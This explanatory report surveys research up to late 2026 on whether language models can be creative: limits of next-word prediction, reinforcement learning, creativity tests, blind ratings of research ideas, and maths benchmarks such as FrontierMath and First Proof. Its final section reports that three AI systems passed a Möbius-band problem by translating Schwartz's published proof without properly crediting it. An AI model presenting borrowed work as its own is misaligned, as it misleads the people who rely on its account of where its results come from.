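*The Socratic PAUSE* (November 2026) describes Zahavy's limit as still under debate. One reason is that laboratories have confirmed some predictions by Co-Scientist, a Google system that proposes hypotheses. People chose which predictions to test, so we can't use the results to estimate how often the system is right. The confirmations also don't prove that it reasoned abductively, though whether it did matters less for automating research.

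Zahavy's proposal about simulated worlds covers only the physical sciences. He thinks mathematics needs a jump too but says little about what it would involve, so the argument is hard to test in mathematics.

### Cannot reach or rarely reaches

Claims about what language models cannot do, such as those Gangloff and Zahavy make, are nearly always false if taken literally. A language model gives some probability to every possible next word, so in principle it could write any text, including a proof that nobody has found yet. (Developers often exclude the least likely words when they run a model, but they can turn this off.) A program that picks words at random could also write any text, so this ability is worth very little.

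It is more useful to ask how small *p* is, where *p* is the chance of success on each attempt. Repeated runs can make up for a *p* of one in a thousand, but if *p* is one in 10^30, no computer will be fast enough, and people can reasonably say that the model cannot do the task.

Failed attempts do little to distinguish these cases. If a model fails *k* times in a row, then by a standard rule of thumb *p* is below 3/*k*, with 95% confidence. So 256 failures show only that *p* is probably below about 1.2%. A model with a *p* of 0.1% would fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time. In a million attempts, roughly the number of rounds that FunSearch needed for its cap set, the same model would succeed about a thousand times. Most experiments on this question use no more than about a thousand attempts per problem, so they can show that success is rare but not that it is impossible.

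### Experiments on next-word prediction

Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, tested whether predicting one word at a time makes models less creative. To rule out contamination, they invented small tasks for which they knew exactly what was in the training data.

Two tasks imitate combinational creativity. In one, the researchers made up a network of "parents", each linked to several "children", and trained a model on triples of two children followed by the parent they share. The model then had to produce new triples. Puns have a similar structure. In "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", the last word links two things that otherwise have little to do with each other, and the writer has to think of it first. In the other combinational task, the model has to produce triangles from a network. In two further tasks, which imitate exploratory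 creativity, it has to produce scrambled lists of links that form a circle or a line when put in the right order.

The score is the share of a model's outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. A model that writes 1,000 triples scores 15% if 600 are copied from the training data, 200 are invalid and 50 repeat other new ones.

The researchers compared ordinary next-word training with a method that makes the model predict the whole answer at once. The second method raised the score of Gemma, a Google model with two billion weights, nearly fivefold on the two combinational tasks. A diffusion model, which fills in all the positions of an answer together over several rounds, also scored up to five times as high as a next-word model of similar size. The next-word models' low scores were mostly due to repeating their training data.

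Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the gap to a shortcut learned in training. A next-word model is given both children before it has to predict the parent, so it learns to identify the parent they share. Training then does little to teach it to choose a parent first. To produce the second child, it has to learn which children go together, and there are many more such pairs than links between parents and children. With 100 parents who have 50 children each, it needs on the order of 250,000 examples instead of 5,000.

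Nagarajan and colleagues describe this as a problem of efficiency and expect the gap to shrink as the training data grows. They also found a simple way to get more varied output. They attached a meaningless random string to each training example and gave the model a new string each time it generated something. The method worked even when the model always chose the most likely next word, and they don't fully understand why.

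The results don't transfer easily to the leading systems of December 2026, because the models were small and the study covered neither reinforcement learning nor long written reasoning. It also left out transformational creativity, and each new answer followed the same pattern as the training examples. Still, the study counts against the common assumption that language models are at least good at recombination.

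### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

Reinforcement learning seems to avoid the recombination argument, because it rewards correct answers whether or not anyone has written down the reasoning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this training enables models to solve problems they could not solve before. It compared models before and after training, allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

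With one attempt, the trained models did much better. With many attempts, the original ("base") models caught up and usually overtook them. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, on olympiad-level problems that were not in its reinforcement learning data:

| Training | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
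| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, including all 19 that a trained version solved. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so some correct answers could have been lucky guesses. To check, Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest problems that the base model got right. Leaving out one unclear case, five of six problems had at least one correct line of reasoning.

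The paper concludes that the training makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but stops it from solving some that it used to solve only rarely. Distillation, where a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, expanded the range of problems it could solve. But this leaves open how the stronger model learned to solve them.

A 2026 study disputes the conclusion. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that the 256-attempt score hides gains. Suppose a model gets a problem right once in eight tries during training. If its true success rate is 1/8, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is already

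1 − (7/8)^256 ≈ 1.

More training on that problem cannot raise the score, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so make it less likely to solve other problems. Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all of 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total it could solve fell. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, the model's score with 256 attempts per problem rose above the base model's on difficult tests. These training problems had no correct attempts to reward, so the training could only make the wrong ones less likely.

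This is good evidence that a falling total can hide real gains, but weaker evidence that the gains are new abilities, because a model can fail a problem 256 times and still have a small but useful chance of solving it. The full method's improvements were small on three of four tests. The largest was on AIME 2025, where the share solved within 256 attempts rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. The experiments used one training set and models of about seven billion weights.

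Other studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model new skills. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that ordinary reinforcement learning gets stuck on problems where every attempt fails, because there is nothing to reinforce, but that a planned sequence of training problems can overcome this. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* found 13 patterns of activity inside models that had no detectable link to reasoning early in training but did by the end. This suggests the training built something new, although a weak early link could have escaped detection. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* cites theoretical work showing that reinforcement learning often needs a base model that already produces good answers reasonably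 often. It also cites experiments in which models learned to combine skills they already had, and says it remains unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that makes the dispute less important. A long argument succeeds only if every step does, so the steps' chances of success multiply. A model that gets each step of a 50-step proof right 70% of the time, independently, will complete the proof about once in 55 million attempts. If training raises the rate to 95% per step, it will succeed about once in 13. The model can then prove something that was practically out of reach, without having learned any new type of step. That would make a large difference to research, even if a critic still calls it sharpening.

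All these comparisons require the base model, which the companies behind the leading systems generally don't release. They also don't let outsiders search the training data. *The Refutability Gap* (2026) cites this as one reason nobody can verify that a model's finding is new, and adds that companies rarely report failed attempts.

### When unseen truths are predictable

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, November 2026) gives a mathematical account of when a model can go beyond its data. It treats discovery as the probability that a model assigns to true statements it has never seen.

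One statistical method estimates how much is missing from a sample. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used the same idea in 2024 to explain why language models make things up. Roughly, if a model's probabilities match the real frequencies of facts, the total probability it gives to unseen statements should be about equal to the share of its training facts that occur only once. They assumed that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which makes sense for arbitrary facts such as strangers' birthdays. Under that assumption, nearly all of the model's new statements will be false, because false statements vastly outnumber true ones.

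Under that assumption, Uzunoglu and colleagues show, discovery is practically impossible for any method of learning. This is about as close as the recombination argument comes to a proof, but it would apply to people as well. It fails in science because the world has patterns, which make some unseen statements much more likely than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a "frontier" of plausible candidates, each with a probability of being true between α and β. They show that, under certain assumptions,

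expected probability of a discovery ≤ β × (*m* + *c* + *s*),

where *m* is the share of training facts that occur once, *c* measures how badly the model's probabilities match reality, and *s* is a sampling error that shrinks as the data grows. If *m* is 20%, β is 50% and the other terms are negligible, at most 10% of the model's statements will be discoveries on average. They also derive a lower bound, which is above zero if the model puts enough of its guesses on the frontier and the error terms are small.

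They tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. The correct answers came from data published after the models' knowledge cutoff. In both fields, models made more discoveries when their training sets contained more facts that occurred only once. The discoveries were new facts of a familiar type, so the experiments don't show that a model could invent a concept like the group.

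The theory also implies that a model that proposes unseen truths will propose falsehoods too. If every candidate on the frontier has a 10% chance of being true, the model will produce about nine false statements for each true one. This is a minor problem if Lean can check them in seconds, but a serious one if each takes a month to test in a laboratory.

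## What do creativity tests and studies of research ideas show?

Psychologists have tested people's creativity since the mid-twentieth century, mostly with short tasks that have no single correct answer. Researchers have given many of these tasks to language models. In other studies, scientists rated research ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had proposed them. These studies address more directly whether AI can take over research.

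### Tests borrowed from psychology

Most of the tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different responses to one prompt. In the Alternative Uses Task, people list new uses for an everyday object, such as a brick. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives building a house as a typical answer and using the brick as a paperweight as a more creative one. Human raters usually score the answers for novelty, so the scores depend partly on the raters' taste.

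The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking have a verbal part and a drawing part. *The interplay of ADHD characteristics and executive functioning*, which used the tests with engineering students, describes one task in which people think of creative uses for a cardboard box and another in which they make pictures from parallel lines. Raters count the responses (fluency), check how rare they are (originality) and, in the verbal part, count the categories they fall into (flexibility). Drawings also earn points for detail, abstract titles and other features.

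The Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and a computer scores them. It represents each word as a list of numbers, based on which other words occur near it in a huge collection of text, and uses these lists to calculate how similar two words are. Ten words make 45 pairs, and

score = 100 × (1 − average similarity of the 45 pairs).

"Shoes" and "soccer" are fairly similar, while "rosemary" and "prickle" are far apart. The 26,585 people in Zhuo and colleagues' data scored 80.86 on average, so their words had an average similarity of about 0.19.

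Models have done well against the average person on creativity tests since at least 2023. Chen and Ding (2023) reported in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* that GPT-4 beat 96% of people on the Divergent Association Task. Haase and Hanel (2025) gave 14 models the Alternative Uses Task in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, and every model's average score was higher than the average person's. However, only 0.28% of the models' answers, or about 1 in 360, reached the level of the top 10% of people.

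Other comparisons conflict. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) cites some experiments in which people did better and others in which models did, and suggests that differences in method probably explain the conflict. Results also depend on which people are tested. In *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, people averaged 76.95 on the Divergent Association Task, so a model that scored 79 would be above that group's average but below that of Zhuo and colleagues' group.

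Zhuo and colleagues also compared 35 models, ranging from 14 million to 2.4 trillion weights. A model ten times as large scored about 1.5 points higher on average, but the gains shrank as the models grew. The same happened when the models wrote plot summaries for films. If these tests measured what research needs, the shrinking gains would be some evidence that making models larger won't by itself overcome a lack of creativity.

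### Why a high score may say little

There are several reasons to doubt that the tests measure what research needs. The first is that models may have seen sample answers in training. Papers and textbooks have printed the Alternative Uses Task with sample answers for decades, so a model that suggests using a brick as a paperweight may be repeating one of those answers. It is hard to tell how much this raises the scores without access to the training data. Copying is less of a concern with the Divergent Association Task, but its scoring depends on which words tend to occur together, which language models learn in training.

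Second, psychologists validated the tests on people. *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* cites a study that followed people for 50 years and found correlations of 0.20 to 0.29 between their Torrance scores and their later personal achievements. These correlations account for only about 4% to 8% of the differences in achievement between people, and we have no reason to assume that even this weak link holds for machines. Fluency is an especially poor measure for a model, because a model can list a thousand uses for a brick in a few minutes.

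Another problem with the Divergent Association Task is that it rewards novelty and ignores whether the words suit any purpose. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) found that leading models scored lower on it than two baselines with no creative ability. They designed a version that also requires the words to fit a context. On that version, smaller model families often did best, while more advanced ones gave more fitting but less novel words. So the choice of test affects which models look most creative, and neither version shows whether a model could think of a good experiment.

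### Many answers, few ideas

A model can give good individual answers and still be a poor source of ideas if it keeps giving the same ones. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found an early sign of this in an online experiment where some people could get ideas for a short story from a language model. Readers rated these people's stories as more creative and enjoyable, especially when the writer was otherwise less creative. But the stories were also more alike than those written without help.

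Later results are mostly similar. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined six results from 1,017 participants and found that help from AI lowered the diversity of ideas by about 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect but one based on few results. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that AI systems' ideas were less diverse than people's in all five datasets, though the models were the older GPT-3 and GPT-4.

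Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave each of more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 answers to each request, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models' answers were also similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group to a weaver.

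Those numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good, varied answers would be. Jiang and colleagues note that randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but most such pairs answer different requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8, which means that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, which suggests that some of the repetition is real.

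Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the time experiment with 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. Answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Neither study asked people for metaphors, and many people might well have said "river" too. Changing the prompt made the models' answers more varied, so at least part of the problem is easy to fix.

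Repetition makes repeated runs less useful for research, because many versions of one bad idea are not much better than a single version.

Models' research ideas may also be alike in their aims and methods. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) worked out which earlier papers had probably led to each of 11,683 published papers, then asked nine models to propose a new idea from the same earlier papers. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas set out to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas, and 23% to 39% used synthesis as their main method, compared with 5%.

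The models' apparent strong preference for Boden's combinational creativity may partly reflect their instructions. They were told to look for gaps across the papers they received, which encourages ideas that connect those papers. The human authors had no such instructions, and their ideas had already passed peer review.

### Blind ratings of research ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto ran the best-known comparison of research ideas from people and a model. They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, to write one proposal each for a new way of prompting language models. A system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced proposals on the same topics. Another model rewrote all the proposals in one style so that the writing wouldn't reveal the source, and 79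 researchers then reviewed them blind.

The reviewers scored the ideas from 1 to 10. For novelty, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 and the human ideas 4.84, a difference too large to put down to chance. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but chance could easily explain both differences.

The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also agreed only a little more often than they would by chance. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to sort ideas into the best and worst quarters, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

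Only about 200 of the 4,000 short ideas the system wrote on each topic were distinct, and new ones became rarer as it went on. The system then had to choose the best ideas, but the most accurate AI judge that Si and colleagues tested agreed with the reviewers only 53% of the time.

### What happened when people carried out the ideas

A proposal can sound original and still fail when someone tries it. For a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out one idea each, with 24 ideas from the AI system and 19 from people. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers on their results. They could change details such as the dataset but not the central method. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

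| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but only weak evidence that the AI ideas were worse than the human ones.

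The reviewers' comments suggest why the scores fell. When they had only a proposal, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Once they had results, they saw that some methods barely improved on simpler ones, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Six AI ideas also included plans for human evaluation, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the conclusions.

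The fall in novelty is harder to explain, since running an experiment does not make an idea less new. The second group of reviewers may have judged novelty more strictly because they had a full paper to compare with earlier work. Their novelty scores for the two groups of ideas were close (4.73 and 4.90), which gives little support to the claim that the model was more original than experts or to the claim that it could only produce stale ideas. Scores from before and after the ideas were carried out were only weakly related in most cases, so we should be cautious about any study that rates ideas nobody has tried.

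### Studies with newer models

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the execution study with models from 2026. The closest study is *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which had six models write research proposals using only papers published up to 2025. Eleven reviewers then compared 96 of these proposals with 96 papers from 2026 in a blind review. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 39 overall and the papers 49. The gap was small for presentation (58 against 63) and much larger for expected success (50 against 71).

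This comparison favours the papers, because their authors had already tried their ideas and could drop the ones that failed. The blinding was also imperfect. Reviewers identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, though they wrongly said the same about 39% of the papers. The six models were small or openly available, so the results may not hold for the leading systems of late 2026. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the papers for soundness and contribution, but reviewers saw only 16 of its proposals, so this may be luck.

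Zhong and colleagues also measured how closely the proposals matched what researchers later published. The models often picked the same problems as researchers but rarely the same methods, and overall their proposals matched the 2026 papers only 18% as much as those papers matched one another. Zhong and colleagues interpret this as a lack of "research taste". But Llama 4 Scout, the model that matched human ideas most often, got the worst reviews, so matching seems to be a poor measure of quality.

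*The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) reports that AI-generated economics research trailed human research by 2.23 standard deviations in idea quality and by 0.90 in execution. This supports the view that ideas are the harder part of research for AI, at least in economics.

AI systems may have become better at judging ideas, though the evidence is indirect. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 6,000 blind comparisons of AI-generated ideas from 105 computer scientists. The best AI judge agreed with the scientists' overall preferences about 73% of the time, but AI judges were noticeably worse at spotting infeasible ideas. The study included no human ideas, so it can't show whether people's ideas are better. It also has the weakness that Si and colleagues found, because the scientists rated proposals that nobody had carried out.

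Repeating the execution study with people would take over 4,000 hours of expert work, but in some fields a machine can now run the experiments. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) had GPT-5 carry out other models' ideas for improving how language models are trained, and between 42% and 78% of the ideas ran. The best of 50 ideas from Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, beat the standard solution on both test problems. Where experiments are cheap and results are easy to measure, a system can find its good ideas by trying them all, even if it is bad at predicting which ones will work.

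## How is creativity measured in mathematics?

Experts can usually agree on whether a mathematical solution is correct, and sometimes a computer can check it. This makes mathematics a good place to test machines for creativity. But showing that a solution took creativity is much harder, because a problem that people solve only with a clever idea may be easy for a machine that knows more or calculates faster.

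### New solutions to old problems

CreativeMath, a benchmark that Ye and colleagues published in 2025, is the mathematical test closest to the Alternative Uses Task. A model receives a competition problem with one or more known solutions and must solve it another way. Other language models then judge whether the new solution is correct and whether it really differs from the ones it was given.

Many competition problems have several published solutions, so a model can do well by recalling one that was not in the prompt. It is also unclear when two solutions count as different, since the same argument written with coordinates may look new to one judge and not to another. Ye and colleagues tested only models from 2024.

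### Building an object to order

Other tests require constructing an object with stated properties, such as a counterexample. Chen and Jiang (2026) point out in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* that this means finding one specific object in a vast set of candidates. DeepMath-Creative, a 2025 benchmark, uses problems of this kind. Its problems are fixed, so later models may have been trained on them.

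*ALPS* (Xie, Ye and Zhang, 2026) presents a benchmark meant to avoid both contamination and human judging. It measures what the paper calls valid creativity, which is producing a solution that is original and provably correct. Each problem is an equation about an unknown operation, written ⋄, that combines members of a set, as a group's operation does. Every such equation holds in a set with only one member, because both sides must equal that member. The solver has to decide whether the equation also holds in some larger set, and prove the answer.

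Xie and colleagues use only equations that cannot hold in any finite set with more than one member. Adding 1 to the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on shows how this can happen. Two different numbers never give the same result, and no number gives 0. This is impossible on a finite set, where a rule that never repeats a result must reach every member. Apart from the one-member case, an equation that forces this behaviour can therefore hold only in an infinite set, so a program can't find the operation by trying larger and larger finite tables.

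The solver describes the operation with a list of simpler equations. Automatic provers check that the original equation follows from the list, and that the list doesn't force all members of the set to be equal. For example, someone who wants *x* = *x* ⋄ (*y* ⋄ *y*) can submit *u* ⋄ *v* = *u*, which means "always return the first item". The original follows at once, and the rule works in a set with two members. (The benchmark excludes this toy equation because it has a finite solution.)

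Eight configurations of automated provers left 4,027 of 4,141 equations unresolved. Xie and colleagues gave 25 of these to GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3, with three tries each and feedback after every try. None solved any. Of o3's 25 final lists, 23 were too strong and forced all members to be equal. On 63 much easier equations, which a simple program can settle in under five seconds, o3 solved six, or nine with hints.

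All three models date from 2025, so these results don't show what systems could do in December 2026. The evidence that the hard equations require creativity is rather weak. Xie and colleagues argue that more computing would not help, because raising the time limit twentyfold, from 30 seconds to ten minutes, resolved only 23 more equations. But ten minutes is still a short time, and the provers had found infinite solutions to 262 other equations in a median time of 0.1 seconds. The hard equations may need a better program rather than a new idea. Xie and colleagues partly accept this, since they claim only that the problem had no routine solution and that the answer is correct, and make no claim about the process.

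### FrontierMath and its creativity ratings

FrontierMath is a set of 350 unpublished maths problems built by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Tiers 1 to 3 range from advanced undergraduate work to early research, and the 50 problems in Tier 4 are harder. Each answer is a number or formula that a computer can check. For Tiers 1 to 3, the problem writers rated from 1 to 5 how much background knowledge, creativity and precise execution each problem needed.

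Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, a review that Google commissioned in 2025, compared these ratings with the model's results. If a lack of creativity was holding the model back, it should have done worse on problems with high creativity ratings. The correlation between creativity ratings and results was −0.09, which could be chance, compared with −0.22 for background and −0.24 for precision. Epoch AI's explanation is that knowledge can replace creativity, because someone who knows more earlier work has less to invent. The ratings may also be unreliable, since different authors probably meant different things by a rating of 4.

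In one sample problem, the solver has to recognise a function as the "stack-sorting map" and then needs a formula about it. Deep Think sometimes recalled the formula from the literature, though it cited the wrong paper. At other times it worked out the first few cases and guessed the pattern. It never derived the formula properly, but an answer checker can't detect that.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) also reports that ChatGPT Agent, the only model with web search, solved 14 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 that no other model had solved, while 32 runs of GPT-5 added only one. This suggests that access to more knowledge may have helped ChatGPT Agent.

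Epoch AI's staff also read models' solutions to competition problems. One problem rotates the parabola *y* = *x*² − 4 by 60 degrees around the origin and asks where the old and new curves meet in the lower right quarter of the plane. According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, which xAI commissioned, models wrote out the equation of the rotated curve, substituted, and solved

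3*x*⁴ + 2√3 *x*³ − 25*x*² − 6√3 *x* + 40 = 0.

A person might notice that the parabola is symmetrical, so rotating it has the same effect as reflecting it in the line *y* = −√3 *x*. The curves meet on that line, which leaves only *x*² + √3 *x* − 4 = 0 to solve. The models' method is longer but just as reliable if the solver makes no mistakes. Deep Think used coordinates less than earlier models did, so this tendency was already changing in 2025.

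In another problem, from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), neither knowledge nor calculation helped much. A snail called Turbo has to cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last contains one hidden monster, and no column contains more than one. Turbo returns to the start whenever he meets a monster, but he remembers where it was. Surprisingly, he needs only three attempts. He first walks along the second row until he finds its monster. The rest of that monster's column must be safe, and he can enter it below the monster from the left or the right. The third row has only one monster, which can block at most one of these routes. If the first monster is at the edge, he needs a staircase-shaped path instead. Grok 4 and Deep Think each failed all ten times. Newer models may succeed, but that would prove little because solutions have been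 public since 2024.

The 2025 IMO was less informative. Experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, but Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that most of the five could be solved with the obvious approach. On the first problem, the models needed paragraphs of algebra for a step that a human solution covered in a sentence. No model solved the sixth problem, which required much more creativity.

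These reviews found AI strong in knowledge and persistence and weak in creativity, but they describe models from 2025. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that even unlimited runs of the models it had tested would solve less than 70% of Tiers 1 to 3. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that by September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems from the harder Tier 4 and then solved the last one that no AI had solved. The best Tier 4 score in July 2025 was about 5%, and Epoch AI now considers the tier saturated.

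Some earlier failures may have been mistakes in the benchmark, because Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems in June 2026. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath, and in 2025 it had the questions and answers to 30 of the 50 Tier 4 problems. But if the 43 problems come from the original 50, access to those answers can't explain GPT-6 Astra's whole score, because OpenAI had not received at least 13 of the 43 and the model missed only about one.

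Even so, saturation does not show whether the model is creative, because given its knowledge and speed, the model may not have needed creativity to solve the problems.

### Unpublished research problems

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, comes closer to real research by using problems from mathematicians' own work that they have solved but not yet published. *First Proof* (2026) describes this as a test of the last and best-specified stage of research, when the question and the framework are already in place.

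The first batch, in February 2026, was informal. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, OpenAI thought at least six of its ten solutions were probably correct. When the organisers tried public models, only two of the ten solutions were correct. Scientific American reported that companies' internal efforts did far better than their public models. But Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* points out that OpenAI's staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry promising strategies, which the rules did not allow. The first batch is therefore poor evidence of what AI could do alone.

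In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every test themselves, with one attempt per problem and no human help. They first tried the candidate problems on several leading models and dropped two whose answers followed quickly from published results. Thirty experts then judged the solutions without knowing which system had written them. *Nature* called the second batch the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

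For seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems produced a solution that received a passing grade. A pass meant that the solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The organisers told referees not to fail a correct and comprehensible solution for poor writing or missing citations, so the main score measures correctness rather than creativity. But they also asked referees whether the solutions contained new ideas. In solutions to three problems, referees found new arguments that differed from the human ones. The most impressive was in a solution to a problem about random processes, which had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks.

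In another case, an AI system missed the human idea but had a different one. Suppose you divide a stake of 1 among independent bets, each of which wins with probability *p*. For which values of *p* do the winning bets carry at least *p* of the stake with probability at least *p*, however you divide the stake? Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov proved that this holds for all *p* up to 10^−46 by noticing a link to an old conjecture about sums of numbers. They considered the link the most important part of their proof. ProofCouncil, a system from an academic team, missed the link but proved the claim for *p* = 2/*k* for every whole number *k* from 6 upwards, a result the referees thought was new.

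The organisers published the third batch on 14 October 2026. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the systems and the models they used. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives the number of problems each system solved.

| System | Underlying models | Solved (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
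| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

First Proof (2026) reports that at least one system solved each of the ten problems, and that GPT-6 Astra's attempts at all ten cost $36. Wrong answers could earn negative scores this time, to encourage systems to submit nothing when unsure. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege submitted no answer to five problems. Its score therefore partly reflects caution.

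ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra's predecessor had each solved two fewer problems in the second batch. The improvement since then probably reflects real progress, but *From Solvers to Research* warns against combining the batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed. Ten problems is also a small sample. The referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution, with no separate score for new ideas, so the third batch is better evidence about automating proofs than about creativity.

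### The paper Möbius band

A problem from the second batch shows why it is hard to judge creativity from a correct solution. If you give a strip of paper a half twist and join the ends, you get a Möbius band. This is easy with a long strip and impossible with a very short one. In 1977 Benjamin Halpern and Charles Weaver conjectured that a strip 1 unit wide must be more than √3 (about 1.73) units long. Richard Schwartz worked on the conjecture on and off for about four years and published a proof in 2025.

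Schwartz's main insight was that every such band contains two straight segments across the strip that lie in the same plane and at right angles to each other, like the bar and stem of a T, though they need not touch. Proving this takes some topology, but the rest of the proof is fairly simple geometry.

Let the strip have length β, and cut the band along the bar of the T. The paper now lies flat as a trapezoid with a height of 1. Its parallel sides have lengths β − *d* and β + *d*, where *d* measures how far the bar slants, and the bar has length √(1 + *d*²). In the twisted band, each parallel side is a curve that joins the two ends of the bar. One curve passes through the near end of the stem. The other passes through the far end, which is at least 1 unit from the line of the bar, because the stem crosses the whole strip. Neither curve can be shorter than the straight-line route through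 the same points. In the case where the shorter side passes through the near end, this gives

β − *d* ≥ √(1 + *d*²) and β + *d* ≥ √(5 + *d*²).

As *d* grows, the first condition requires a larger β and the second allows a smaller one. They balance at *d* = 1/√3, where both require β to be at least √3. (The other case corresponds to a negative *d* and requires an even longer strip.)

For First Proof, Schwartz replaced the paper with a surface made of triangles that stretch in some directions and shrink in others. His theorem doesn't cover such surfaces, but the same argument works because the bar and stem get longer while the edges of the strip get shorter. He expected that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, and that someone who didn't know it might need years. He wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his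 own.

Three of the four systems passed, but Abouzaid and colleagues found that all three had translated his published proof without properly crediting it. Some even reused his labels for the parts of the diagram. One of the three was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which solved the problem with a single prompt for about $12.

Most people would have needed a major insight to solve this problem from scratch. The AI systems got that insight from Schwartz, as a well-read student could have. So we can't tell from a test problem alone whether solving it takes creativity, because that depends on what the solver already knows.

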